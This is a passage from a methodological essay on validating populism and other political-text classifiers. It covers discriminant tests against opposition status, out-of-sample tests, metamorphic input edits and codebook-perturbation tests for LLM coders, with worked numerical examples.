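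| Type of sentence | Chance of being flagged | Share in opposition | Share in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populist attack | 80% | 3% | 3% |
| Ordinary criticism of the government | 45% | 20% | 2% |
| Anything else | 2% | 77% | 95% |
| **Sentences flagged** | | **12.9%** | **5.2%** |

The party's score falls by more than half although its populism has not changed. The classifier passes the test because of its error, so the drop Behler and Guenther found cannot show that PopBERT distinguishes populism from opposition.

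### Populism or ordinary opposition

Being in opposition changes how parties speak in general. In *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (2026), a classifier predicted the party behind each speech, and its errors changed with the coalitions. Most of the People's Party speeches that it misclassified as Social Democratic date from before the People's Party first governed with the radical-right FPÖ. It misclassified People's Party speeches as FPÖ speeches only during or after that first coalition. Any classifier trained on parliamentary speeches could pick up such patterns.

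Behler and Guenther's regression is a partial check, because it also estimates differences between the parties after controlling for their time in government. The figures show each party's anti-elitism relative to the AfD, in standard deviations.

| | Without adjustment | Adjusted for time in government |
|---|---|---|
| Die Linke | −0.57 | −0.58 |
| Greens | −0.66 | −0.57 |
| SPD | −0.91 | −0.66 |
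| FDP | −0.92 | −0.66 |
| CDU/CSU | −1.01 | −1.03 |

The AfD stays more than half a standard deviation ahead of every other party, so being in opposition does not explain its lead. However, the AfD entered parliament only in October 2017, and its figure is based on little more than a year of speeches.

Behler and Guenther write that neither the order of the parties nor the relative size of their differences changes strongly, but this does not hold for the parties behind the AfD. Die Linke's lead over the SPD shrinks from 0.34 to 0.07, and its small lead over the Greens disappears. Much of the apparent difference in anti-elitism between these parties may have reflected how often they governed.

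The CDU/CSU row also looks wrong. These parties governed for about 20 of the 28 years, so the adjustment should have changed their figure a lot, as it did the SPD's. It changed by only 0.015, in the same direction as the figure for Die Linke, which never governed. The regression probably counted the CDU/CSU as never having been in government. If so, the estimated drop of 0.44 is based only on the SPD, the Greens and the FDP.

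A proper discriminant test needs a separate measure of the neighbouring concept. *Measuring Negative Campaigning across Languages with Large Language Models* (2025), a study of 18 million tweets from 19 countries, measures negativity, government status and populism separately. It uses a model to measure negativity in the tweets, a yes-or-no variable for whether the party was in the cabinet when it posted, and the POPPA expert survey for the party's populism rating.

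Researchers could use the same separation to test PopBERT. They would give each speech an anti-elitism score from PopBERT and a negativity score from another classifier, then compare opposition parties from the same period. If PopBERT detects more than negativity, its scores should follow the experts' populism ratings more closely than the negativity scores do. The Bundestag has too few opposition parties for a precise answer, so people would also need to label a sample of opposition sentences as populist attacks or ordinary criticism. Researchers could then measure how often PopBERT flags ordinary criticism, a rate assumed to be 45% in the invented example.

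### Changes within a party

A correlation between a classifier's party averages and expert ratings does not show whether the classifier detects change over time. Randomly shuffling a party's scores among elections would leave its average, and therefore the correlation, unchanged. To test whether a classifier detects change, researchers need outside ratings of the same party at different dates.

The V-Party expert survey is the broadest source of such ratings. Party Facts, a database that links datasets on political parties, lists V-Party as covering 3,499 parties in 178 countries between 1900 and 2019. A researcher can subtract each party's average from its ratings, do the same with the classifier's scores, and check whether the remaining changes over time are related.

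Jankowski and Huber did the equivalent for the manifesto scores of Di Cocco and Monechi, using the 15 parties with data for at least four elections. If the classifier's scores had risen as much as V-Party's expert ratings, the slope would have been 1. The estimate was −0.12 (95% interval about −0.85 to 0.61), so the classifier's scores did not rise as much as the experts' ratings, but they could have risen half as much. Jankowski and Huber do not treat this result as sufficient evidence on its own, because V-Party has problems too.

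One problem is that V-Party's experts rate past elections from memory. An expert who knows that a party later became radical may rate its early years too high, which hides the change. One who remembers a dramatic story of radicalisation may exaggerate the change.

The other problem is that a survey can compare parties well but track changes within each party poorly, because a party's own ratings vary little and errors make up a larger share of that variation. Suppose parties' real levels of populism have a standard deviation of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each party's own level moves between elections with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each rating contains random error with a standard deviation of 0.07. About 95% of the variation in the ratings is then real. After the researcher subtracts each party's average, only about a third of the remaining variation is real, and even a perfect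 classifier would have a correlation of about 0.58 with the adjusted ratings.

The PopuList cannot show gradual change because it does not measure degrees of populism. The World Populism Dataset generally carries a party's populist traits over from one election to the next unless there is evidence of change, so a classifier that detected a real but unnoticed change would not match it. *The state of populism* (2025) describes a second wave of the POPPA survey, run in 2023. Repeating the survey avoids relying on memory, but two waves give only one measure of change per party.

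For PopBERT, even that comparison would require new speeches, because its original corpus ends in 2021. Only four party groups in the corpus sat in both terms, so it provides only four changes for comparison. In their preprint, Erhard and colleagues found higher scores in the second term but warned that the language of the two periods might differ in other ways.

A score can also change because of how the texts were prepared, as it did for the two versions of Die Linke's 2005 manifesto. To check for a related problem, *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025), which measures how negatively politicians talk about other parties, plots the number of references to politicians and parties over time. Readers can then see whether a jump in the score coincides with a sharp change in the amount of usable text. One of its plots leaves out any year in which a party made fewer than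 ten references to other domestic parties.

### Using the same result twice

Researchers who use the fall in anti-elitism to validate a classifier cannot also report that fall as a discovery. Erhard and colleagues come close to using a result both ways in their preprint. They introduce their ranking of politicians as a check on PopBERT's construct validity, then describe the AfD's takeover of the top places as a "notable" trend. They draw few conclusions from the trend, but a reader who accepts the ranking as validation learns nothing new from it.

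A single result can give limited support to both the classifier and the theory. In this invented example, a researcher is initially 50% sure that the classifier is valid and 80% sure that the theory is true. A valid classifier has a 90% chance of showing a drop if the theory is true and a 10% chance if the theory is false. An invalid one has a 50% chance of showing a drop in either case.

| | Probability beforehand | Probability of a drop | Both together |
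|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier valid, theory true | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Classifier valid, theory false | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Classifier invalid, theory true | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Classifier invalid, theory false | 10% | 50% | 5% |

A drop occurs in 62% of all cases. A researcher who sees one should be 60% sure that the classifier is valid (37/62) and 90% sure that the theory is true (56/62). It is a mistake to declare the classifier valid because of the drop and then treat its validity as settled, because that leaves only the first two rows and makes the theory look 97% certain (36/37).

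Researchers can avoid this by sorting their predictions into two lists before they run the classifier. Well-established predictions go on the validation list, with the expected direction, the smallest effect that counts as a success, and what the researcher will do if the prediction fails. Open questions go on the research list, and their results are never used as evidence that the classifier works. In a study with PopBERT, the validation list could include the prediction that parties use less anti-elitist language after they enter government. The research list could include the question of whether other parties used more people-centric language after the AfD entered parliament.

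The validation list should include at least one prediction that would fail if the most likely rival explanation were true. For example, a classifier that merely detects criticism of the government would pass a test of whether a party's scores change when it enters government, but would give wrong answers to every research question that involves a change of government. It would fail if the list also predicted low scores for harsh but purely technical criticism.

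Outside measures also lose their value as evidence if researchers use them to improve the classifier. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina chose not to revise their prompt until its scores matched the survey, because the match would then have been a product of the revisions. They advise researchers who do tune a prompt this way to set aside a final group of texts and not use it for any tuning decisions. A match on those texts shows only that the agreement with the survey extends to new texts from the same setting. If the survey measures something other than the intended construct, the tuned prompt will too.

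## Tests on texts from outside the training data

Erhard and colleagues tested PopBERT on held-out sentences from the same parliament and the same eight years as its training data, and probably often from the same deputies. A researcher can't infer from a good score on those sentences how PopBERT would do on Facebook posts, Austrian debates or Bundestag speeches from the 1990s.

*Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) cites earlier work in which classifiers identified the political leaning of politicians and politically vocal Twitter users with more than 90% accuracy, but reached barely 65% for ordinary users.

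### Why classifiers fail on new texts

The most obvious reason a classifier may fail on texts from another period is that the vocabulary differs. In the 1990s, German politicians attacked the Treuhand, the agency that sold off East German state firms. Speeches from 2013 to 2021 will contain few such attacks, so a model trained on them may not recognise the agency as an elite.

Precision, and therefore F1, is lower where populism is rarer, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. A researcher who looks only at F1 could wrongly conclude that the classifier has become worse at recognising populism.

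The hardest case is a label that changes its meaning. *Grounding the Comparative Turn in Communications*, a framework for validating text measures across languages, gives the example of "socialism", which can evoke authoritarian rule in parts of Eastern Europe, while American conservatives use it as a general insult. PopBERT could have similar trouble in Switzerland, where voters decide so many questions in referendums that politicians routinely say *das Volk* (the people) has decided something. Retraining on Swiss examples might fix that. But the right-wing populist Swiss People's Party governs together with the other largest parties, so someone would still have to decide whether its attacks on the government are attacks on an elite.

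### PopBERT's 17 statements

Erhard and colleagues tested PopBERT on 17 statements from outside its training data that earlier studies had presented as typical of populism. Thirteen came from Facebook posts and four from American presidential campaign speeches. PopBERT detected anti-elitism or people-centrism in 16 of them (94%), which the researchers take as strong evidence that it can detect populism in new texts.

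With 17 statements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 99.9%. A bigger problem is that all 17 are positive examples, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 17 out of 17. PopBERT is more selective than that, flagging fewer than 10% of Bundestag sentences for either dimension. But many of the statements are several sentences long, which gives PopBERT more chances to flag each one, and the test doesn't show how often it flags an ordinary Facebook post. Experts also chose the statements as prototypes to illustrate a concept, and most populism in real texts is less clear.

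Counting either dimension as a success makes the test easier still. The preprint lists the scores for each statement, and 13 of the 17 statements are labelled "populism" rather than with a single dimension. PopBERT found both dimensions in only five of these, anti-elitism alone in three, and people-centrism alone in the other five. One of those last five is an AfD post that plainly opposes the elite and the people, contrasting "those up there" with "us down here". It scored 1.00 for people-centrism and 0.01 for anti-elitism, and counted as a success.

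The published model might do better or worse on these statements, because retraining changed some scores considerably. The sentence about class warfare against the majority of taxpayers scored 0.99 for people-centrism in the preprint, but 0.35, just above the new threshold of 0.30, in a copy of the published model's documentation on AlphaNeural.

Erhard and colleagues also translated the foreign statements into German and replaced some of the references, so that "Washington" became "Berlin" and the French railway company SNCF became the German *Bahn*. This was reasonable for a German model, but it removed some of the unfamiliar vocabulary that an out-of-sample test should include.

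The one miss in the preprint, which scored 0.00 on both dimensions, is a politician's remark that a writer supports him as a representative of the people and not of business. The preprint calls the sentence idiosyncratic and gives its label as people-centrism. The published article instead attributes its single miss to the sentence expressing "restoring sovereignty", a dimension of populism outside PopBERT's definition. If this is the same sentence, that explanation is not very convincing, because the PopBERT codebook counts a speaker's claim to represent the people as people-centrism. A simpler explanation is that *Volksvertreter*, the German word for "representative of the people", is also an ordinary word for a member of parliament.

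Erhard and colleagues are more cautious about other time periods. They write that they cannot evaluate how PopBERT performs in them because their sample of sentences is time-specific.

### From Facebook to the Knesset

Mor-Lan and colleagues ran a stronger test of their classifier, which detects 12 social identities in Israeli politicians' Facebook posts. They applied it to speeches from the same period in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and had people label 500 sentences from the speeches. The average F1 over the 12 identities was 0.72 on the speeches, compared with 0.74 on Facebook, and they conclude that the classifier generalises.

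The average hides some large changes.

| Identity | F1, Facebook | F1, Knesset |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Liberal | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Rightist | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Security-oriented | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Zionist | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Ultra-Orthodox | 0.65 | 0.74 |

For "Conservative", precision in the Knesset was only 0.33. Based on the published figures, the classifier flagged about 42 sentences, of which about 14 were correct. Even allowing for the small sample, its true precision is probably below 50%. This makes it unreliable for studying conservative rhetoric in parliament, though it would probably be adequate for studying Zionist rhetoric there.

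The sample also made recall look better than it was. Mor-Lan and colleagues describe the test as precision-oriented because they deliberately included many sentences that the classifier had flagged. In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 sentences express an identity, and the classifier flags 200 sentences, 140 of them correctly. It misses 60, so its recall is 70%. A researcher who labels 100 flagged and 100 rejected sentences will find about 70 hits and probably one miss or none. Without weighting the two groups by their size, the researcher will report a recall of nearly 100%. The Knesset sample was less extreme, because a sentence flagged for one identity could reveal a miss for another. Still, the sample contained about 1.2 identities per sentence, compared with 0.9 in the Facebook data, so the two F1 scores are not quite comparable.

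### From Donald Trump to European populists

A classifier trained on one speaker may learn that speaker's habits. In *Identifying Fine-grained Forms of Populism in Political Discourse*, Chalkidis, Brandl and Aslanidis (2026) trained several models on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign speeches, in which students had labelled about 15,000 sentences for anti-elitism and people-centrism. The researchers trained on the first 56 speeches and tested on the last 14, which is stricter than a random split because the test speeches come later.

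RoBERTa, a relative of the model behind PopBERT, performed best, with an average F1 of 0.75. Large language models given only instructions and the approximate share of each label scored lower, with 0.60 for Qwen 3 14B and 0.62 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

RoBERTa lost its lead over the two language models when Chalkidis and colleagues tested the models on about 1,800 sentences from speeches by Marine Le Pen, Alice Weidel, Herbert Kickl, Éric Zemmour and Alexis Tsipras. Its F1 fell by about 24 points, to roughly 0.51. The language models did about as well as before and scored some 10 points higher than RoBERTa.

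RoBERTa's loss on populist sentences was probably larger than 24 points, because the average includes its F1 for neutral sentences, which was 0.98 on Trump's speeches. If the neutral score had stayed the same, the scores for anti-elitism and people-centrism would have fallen by 36 points on average, from 0.63 to about 0.27.

Chalkidis and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa had overfitted to Trump's style, meaning it had learned features of the training speeches that do not carry over to other speeches. Their analysis of influential words supports this, as it shows that RoBERTa relied on words such as "rigged", "Washington" and "Hillary" to detect anti-elitism. Alice Weidel, for example, is unlikely to mention Hillary Clinton. Erhard and colleagues replaced references of this kind in their 17 statements.

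The country, the language and the people labelling the speeches changed along with the speaker. The European speeches were in French, German and Greek, although the researchers also tested machine translations into English. Any of these changes could partly explain the fall in F1.

The comparison also does not show that large language models are more robust in general. The versions tested on the European speeches had not been trained on Trump's, so they had little adaptation to his style that could hurt their performance. Qwen 3 14B reached 0.74 on Trump's speeches after the researchers trained it on them. Testing that version on the European speeches would show whether the advantage comes from the type of model or from the lack of special training.

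A change of genre alone can lower a classifier's performance. *Comparative Insights from 12 Machine Learning Models in Extracting Economic Ideology* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise economic ideology in party manifestos. Its F1-type scores for three categories were 0.66, 0.57 and 0.49 on manifestos, but were lower on 900 sentences from the British House of Commons that the study's author had labelled.

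### Older speeches and other languages

Behler and Guenther compared the Weimar Republic with the Federal Republic, so they needed PopBERT to work on much older speeches. They recognised that the original validation did not cover these speeches and ran their own, using GPT-4 instead of human coders. For each period and dimension, GPT-4 scored the 1,000 speeches with the highest PopBERT scores and the 100 with the lowest.

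| | Correlation, anti-elitism | Correlation, people-centrism |
|---|---|---|
| Weimar Republic | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Federal Republic, 1991–2018 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

They conclude that PopBERT is valid for both republics. The correlation is lower for the later speeches, although they are closer to PopBERT's training data than the speeches from the 1920s. The sampling is a more likely explanation than a real difference in accuracy. The top 1,000 speeches are 2.5% of the Weimar speeches but only 0.5% of the later ones, so the later sample may consist mostly of speeches with similarly high scores. A narrower range of scores lowers a correlation even if the classifier is equally accurate.

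The correlations are some evidence that PopBERT can rank Weimar speeches, although the two models may share errors. They are much weaker evidence that it can compare levels of anti-elitism between periods. Behler and Guenther report that about 7% of the language in Weimar speeches was anti-elitist, compared with 6% in the Federal Republic. Wrongly flagging one more sentence in a hundred in older German could produce the whole difference. To check this, people who know the period would have to label Weimar sentences.

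Comparisons between languages have the same problem. *Grounding the Comparative Turn in Communications* recommends that researchers show that a measure relates to its concept in the same way in every language and country. That includes checking whether the text sources are comparable and calculating precision and recall separately for each language.

Few researchers validate their work this thoroughly. The framework draws on a review of 854 text-analysis studies from 2016 to 2020. About 45% of these studies justified the comparability of their document samples, 30% compared their output with other measures, and only 10% reported validating their choice of model.

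If a researcher can't make the measure comparable, the framework suggests limiting the claims to single countries or to a subset of comparable ones. Behler and Guenther could likewise limit their claims by period. A rise in anti-elitism within the Weimar years would still be meaningful if PopBERT's error rates stayed constant during those years, even if the level could not be compared with today's.

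### A better test for PopBERT

As a first step that needs no new labels, researchers could retrain PopBERT without the AfD's sentences and test it on those, or train it on the first parliamentary term and test it on the second. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) tested a propaganda classifier this way. The classifier did about as well on news sources missing from its training data as on a random split, but had more difficulty with new political orientations. A populism classifier could well have the same weakness.

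A full test needs new texts, preferably from sources that each differ from the training data in one main way. Facebook posts by Bundestag deputies from 2013 to 2021 would differ in medium, speeches in the Austrian parliament would differ in country, and Bundestag speeches from the 1990s would differ in period. If PopBERT failed on only one of these sources, the way that source differs would probably explain the failure.

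The test also needs a new sample from PopBERT's original corpus. The published precision of 0.81 for anti-elitism is a poor baseline because it was measured on unusually difficult sentences labelled by the original five coders. The same people should label the sentences from the original corpus and those from outside it, in random order and without knowing PopBERT's scores.

The number of flagged sentences they need depends on how small a drop the researcher wants to detect. For two samples of equal size:

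n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the classifier's precision on the old and new sources, and n is the number of flagged sentences from each. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop at the usual 5% significance level. The table uses the published precision as a starting point.

| Drop in precision | Anti-elitism, from 0.81 | People-centrism, from 0.70 |
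|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,060 per source | 1,370 per source |
| 10 points | 280 per source | 350 per source |
| 20 points | 80 per source | 90 per source |

Detecting a 10-point drop for anti-elitism therefore takes about 280 flagged sentences from each of the four sources, or 1,120 in total. These sentences should come from different speeches. Checking 300 rejected sentences per source as well would give a rough idea of what PopBERT misses.

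The most important negative test cases are harsh but non-moral criticisms of a government, because a classifier that merely detects opposition would misclassify them. PopBERT may well have this weakness. In the preprint, it gives an anti-elitism score of 0.98 to a sentence saying that research and education saw nothing but financial stagnation while the Greens were in government. The sentence, which was drawn at random from those with similar scores, contains no obvious moral accusation.

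To measure how often this happens, the researcher should draw sentences about ministers or governing parties at random, whether or not PopBERT flagged them, and have coders separate moral attacks from other criticism. If PopBERT flagged 20% of 250 non-moral criticisms from a source, that false-positive rate would have a margin of error of about 5 points. Unlike precision, this rate doesn't depend on how common populism is in the source.

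A test needs both positives and negatives from each source. Jung and colleagues had the opposite problem from PopBERT's 17 statements, because their British and Montenegrin speeches contained hardly any populism. As a result, Krippendorff's alpha among the human graders was 0 in both countries, compared with 0.955 in Turkey. The speeches varied too little to show whether the graders or the models could recognise a populist speech from those countries.

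The results should be separate for each source, as in this invented example.

| | Precision, anti-elitism | Non-moral criticism flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bundestag, 2013–2021 | 0.78 | 12% |
| Facebook posts | 0.80 | 15% |
| Austrian parliament | 0.76 | 14% |
| Bundestag, 1990s | 0.54 | 38% |
| Average | 0.72 | 20% |

The separate figures show that PopBERT works about as well on Facebook and in Austria as on the kind of text it was trained on, but that it is unsuitable for measuring a rise in populism since the 1990s. The average obscures this difference because it shows only a modest loss in performance.

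### What a few hundred new labels can fix

When a classifier fails on a new source, labelling some of the new texts and training on them is often the cheapest remedy. *Scaling Crowdsourced Election Monitoring* (2025) describes a model trained on reports about Kenyan elections and applied to Nigerian ones. Its F1 was 59% without any Nigerian labels and 63% after further training on a small number of them. A model trained from scratch on the same Nigerian labels reached 45%, so the Kenyan data were still useful.

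Erhard and colleagues recommend the same approach for using PopBERT on newspapers or social media. The researcher can also use new labels without retraining, either to choose a better threshold for the new source or to estimate the classifier's error rates on it and correct the share of populist sentences. The researcher has to set some of the labels aside for the final test.

New labels are less helpful when coders disagree. Chalkidis and colleagues had an expert relabel the test sentences from Trump's speeches. RoBERTa's F1 was 0.75 against the students' labels and 0.80 against the expert's, although its predictions were the same. The students' labels scored only 0.74 against the expert's. A change of coders can therefore move a score by several points, which matters when a researcher wants to detect a drop of 10 points.

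Using the same coders for both sources partly solves this problem, but they may still find one source harder to label. For example, they might agree about most anti-elitist Facebook posts but disagree about half of the Austrian speeches. PopBERT's precision in Austria could then be 0.75 if one coder is enough to label a sentence anti-elitist, and 0.45 if a majority must agree. Labelling another thousand Austrian sentences would reduce the sampling error in both figures but would not narrow the gap between them.

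## Altering the input and watching the output

Coders who disagree about whether a sentence is anti-elitist can usually agree that correcting a typo in it should not change the label. A researcher can therefore test a classifier without knowing the correct label by scoring a text before and after an edit and comparing the two scores.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted this idea from software engineering, where it is called metamorphic testing. An engineer may not know the right results for a search query, but knows that adding a filter should never make the list longer. The paper's CheckList method includes two kinds of test that need no labels: invariance tests, where an edit to the text should leave the predicted label unchanged, and directional tests, where an edit should move the score in a known direction.

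They tried both on sentiment classifiers, using unlabelled tweets to airlines. The table shows how often each classifier failed.

| Edit | Expected result | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch place names | Same label | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Switch people's names | Same label | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | Same label | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
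| Add an insult, such as "You are lame" | Score does not become more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 13.2% |

The commercial programs date from November 2019, so the figures don't measure what these companies sell now. RoBERTa's result is still useful, because it scored 94.8% accuracy on a standard benchmark but rated 13.2% of the tweets noticeably more positive after someone added an insult.

A program that gave every tweet the same score would pass all four tests, because even the directional test only rules out movement of more than 0.1 in the wrong direction. For a populism classifier, a better test would require the score to move in the right direction by some minimum amount.

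### One sentence, four edits

Under PopBERT's codebook, the invented sentence "The ministers in Berlin have betrayed the hard-working people of this country" is both anti-elitist and people-centric. A researcher could edit it in these ways:

| Edit | Anti-elitism | People-centrism |
|---|---|---|
| "in Berlin" becomes "in Vienna" | Same label | Same label |
| "betrayed" becomes "miscalculated the pensions of" | Falls | No firm expectation |
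| "the hard-working people of this country" becomes "their coalition partner" | Same label | Falls |
| "have betrayed" becomes "have never betrayed" | Falls | No firm expectation |

Each edit tests for a different shortcut. A classifier that only detects criticism of the government will fail the second edit, because the sentence is still critical without the moral accusation. One that looks for the word "betrayed" will pass the second edit but fail the fourth, and one that treats every attack on ministers as an appeal to the people will fail the third.

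Two cells have no prediction because the edited sentences still praise the people as hard-working, and trained coders could reasonably disagree about whether that is enough. The test loses its main advantage if coders dispute the expected result.

PopBERT's codebook supplies one good pair of test sentences. A sentence saying "the Merkel dictatorship" has made a mistake should get a clearly higher anti-elitism score than one saying "the government" has. Erhard and colleagues also replaced "Washington" with "Berlin" in their foreign examples, and scoring both versions would have made this an invariance test.

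Researchers should look at the scores as well as the labels. With PopBERT's threshold of about 0.42 for anti-elitism, a fall from 0.99 to 0.50 leaves the label unchanged, while a fall from 0.43 to 0.41 reverses it.

Editing one sentence only illustrates the method, so a test would apply each edit to a hundred or more sentences. At that scale, some edits can change a sentence's meaning by accident. Replacing "Berlin" with "Brussels", for instance, would turn a complaint about the national government into one about the European Union. Someone who hasn't seen the classifier's scores should read the edited sentences and remove those that no longer mean what the researcher intended.

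### Changing the codebook instead of the text

When an LLM classifies texts from written instructions, researchers can edit the instructions too. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2025) designed seven tests to find out whether a model applies the definitions in a codebook or relies on what the category names usually mean.

The difference matters in the dataset they used, which covers political violence in Pakistan. Its codebook generally reserves "riot" for violence that doesn't involve the police. A protest that ends in a clash with officers is a "violent political demonstration", although many English speakers would call it a riot.

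| Test | What the researcher does | What the model should do | Labels needed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal labels | Uses the normal codebook | Return a label from the codebook | No | Three of four models did well |
| 2. Definition recovery | Submits a definition copied from the codebook | Return the label it defines | No | Three of four did well |
| 3. Codebook examples | Submits an example copied from the codebook | Return the label given there | No | Three of four did well |
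| 4. Category order | Reverses or shuffles the categories | Return the same label as before | No | Order affected all four |
| 5. Exclusion rule | Adds an arbitrary exception to the codebook, a trigger word to the text, both or neither | Drop the label only if both are present | Yes | Both models tested did poorly |
| 6. Generic labels | Renames the categories LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on | Return the new name for the same definition | Yes | Both did worse than with the normal names |
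| 7. Swapped labels | Attaches each name to a different definition | Follow the definition | Yes | Both did worse than with the normal names |

The four models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Halterman and Keith dropped OLMo-7B because it did so badly on the early tests, and they ran the last three tests only on Mistral-7B and Llama-8B.

The first three tests are very easy. A model can pass the second and third by matching identical strings of words, so a failure is a good reason to reject the model, but a pass is little evidence of how it will handle a new text.

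The exclusion test is much more demanding. For their preprint, Halterman and Keith (2024) added a note that a category "does not apply if the document discusses an elephant" and inserted a sentence supporting elephants into the texts. They tested all four combinations, with the note and the sentence each present or absent. A model that ignored the note would still be right in three of them, so they counted a success only when the model got all four right.

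Halterman and Keith list the sixth and seventh tests as requiring labels because they score both tests with F1. A researcher without labels could instead compare the model's outputs before and after altering the input. If "riot" is renamed LABEL_3, every text that the model previously classified as "riot" should now get LABEL_3. The comparison would not show whether those texts described riots.

Removing parts of the codebook had a similar result. Mistral-7B's F1 was 0.20 when it was given only the category names and their definitions, and rose to 0.29 when it was given the names alone. In another dataset, Mistral labelled an event a "rally" when that word appeared in the first sentence, although the event clearly fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration.

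In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) later repeated three of the tests on a harder task. They had four small open models read news reports and classify what one political actor had done to another, using 15 categories such as threats, protests and aid. A detailed codebook raised the average F1 to 0.633, from 0.457 with category names alone.

Yet reversing the order of the entries in that codebook changed 21.2% of the labels on a subset of 312 texts. Accuracy barely changed, from 61.9% to 62.5%, because the reversal corrected about as many labels as it spoiled. Checking accuracy alone would not have revealed that so many labels depended on the order of the entries.

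Under the detailed codebook, the models' F1 was 0.52 with generic names and 0.08 with swapped names. The drop suggests that the models relied on the names, since a model that ignored the definitions and used only the names would score close to zero on the swapped version. However, He and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts still contained some of the original names in the instructions and examples, so the models received contradictory guidance. It is unclear how human coders would have handled it. The reordering result is stronger evidence because nothing in that prompt was contradictory.

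Neither study included the largest models of its time, which may follow a codebook much more closely. Researchers who use a newer model can run the first four tests before paying anyone to label texts.

### When rewording changes the result

Rewording a prompt can change the output a lot, and researchers do this in real studies, whereas they would not swap the category names. Some of the clearest examples come from moral foundations theory, according to which people base their moral judgments on a few basic concerns, such as care and authority.

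*GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* (Rathje, Mirea and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo on Reddit comments from a set of 16,123 that people had labelled for moral foundations. Each prompt defined one foundation and asked whether the comment expressed it, yes or no. According to Pita, GPT-4 found only about 15% of the comments that human coders had marked for authority, and GPT-4 Turbo found about 5%.

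Bulla and colleagues (2025) instead showed the model all the foundations at once and asked which ones applied. Pita reports that GPT-4 then used the authority label far too often, with a precision of 0.13 to 0.19. He treats this as a reversal caused by the prompt.

The figures he gives don't establish that by themselves. One is recall and the other is precision, and a model with 0.15 for both would apply the label exactly as often as the human coders did. The two results also come from separate studies, which may have differed in more than the prompt.

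Pita's other example is cleaner because the texts stayed the same. In a 2024 study by Abdurahman and colleagues, a model applied the authority label 96% more often than human coders. After the researchers added worked examples to the prompt, it applied the label 38% less often than the coders. If the coders had marked 100 comments, the model's count would have dropped from 196 to 62. Depending on the prompt, a researcher could have greatly overestimated or underestimated how common authority was.

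Pita writes that results for care remained stable across the three studies, but stable results can still be mediocre. In the study by Rathje and colleagues, the F1 for care was 0.53 with GPT-4 and 0.50 with GPT-4 Turbo.

Some changes to a prompt make little difference. Rathje and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label emotions in Indonesian tweets using an English prompt and its Indonesian translation. The two sets of labels agreed almost perfectly (a weighted kappa of 0.95). This may be because emotions such as anger and joy are easier to recognise than respect for authority.

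*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that for most models, small changes to the prompt altered labels more often on texts that the human coders had disagreed about. Explicit classification rules also improved agreement with people more than techniques such as telling the model to act as an expert.

Rewording tests are therefore more useful when run separately on texts that coders agree about and texts they dispute. If rewording changes the labels of the agreed texts, the model or the prompt is unreliable. If it changes only the labels of the disputed texts, the codebook probably needs a better rule for them.

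The researcher should write several prompts that a colleague would accept as equivalent and calculate the final result with each. If a party's populist share is 14% with one prompt and 22% with another, a 3-point difference between two parties means very little unless it appears with every prompt.

### Splitting populism into smaller questions

Pita's own proposal, published in June 2026, is a method called grain calibration, which is meant to show how a label was reached. The researcher splits the construct into the components its theory requires and turns each into one or more yes-or-no questions. The model answers each question separately and quotes the text that supports its answer. A stated rule, applied outside the model, then combines the answers into a label.

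Pita uses care as an example. The text must refer to suffering or vulnerability, the welfare of a sentient being must be at stake, and the writer must take a moral stance towards it. The last condition excludes a doctor's neutral report of an injury, even though it contains many words about harm.

For populism, the questions could follow Mudde's definition:

| Sentence | Is there an elite? | Is it blamed in moral terms? | Are the people set against it? | Populist? |
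|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ministers have betrayed the hard-working people. | Yes: "the ministers" | Yes: "betrayed" | Yes: "the hard-working people" | Yes |
| The ministers have betrayed their coalition partner. | Yes: "the ministers" | Yes: "betrayed" | No | No |
| The ministers have miscalculated next year's deficit. | Yes: "the ministers" | No | No | No |

All three answers must be yes here, though PopBERT's separate anti-elitism label would need only the first two. If the model wrongly classified the third sentence as anti-elitist, the researcher could see from its answers, but not from a single populism score, that it had quoted "miscalculated" as moral blame, and could then rewrite that question.

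Pita would estimate the weight of each answer from human labels, typically with a logistic regression. Suppose each yes adds 4 to the log odds that a sentence is populist, starting from −10. Three yeses give log odds of 2, or a probability of 88%, while two give −2, or 12%. The fitted rule then comes close to requiring all three components, as the theory does. If the weight for moral blame were near zero, the researcher would have to revise the question or how the concept was split.

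A low weight might also result from coding errors. If the coders often marked non-moral criticism as populist, the regression would give moral blame little weight. Pita suggests that the weights could sometimes reveal such problems in the human labels, but only if there are independent grounds for trusting the components.

No direct evidence yet shows that the method works. Pita's article contains no original data and leaves the full demonstration, on moral foundations, to a forthcoming paper. He points out that in the speed-dating study by Matz and colleagues, breaking the task into parts roughly doubled the variance that the model's predictions explained. That result is encouraging, but Matz and colleagues chose the parts after the fact and were predicting an outcome, whereas Pita wants to derive them from a theory to measure a concept.

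Smaller questions can also have shortcuts. Pita describes a study in which researchers split the coding of students' comments into steps. One step was meant to identify comments where a student developed an argument, but the researchers prompted the model to look for words such as "think" and "believe".

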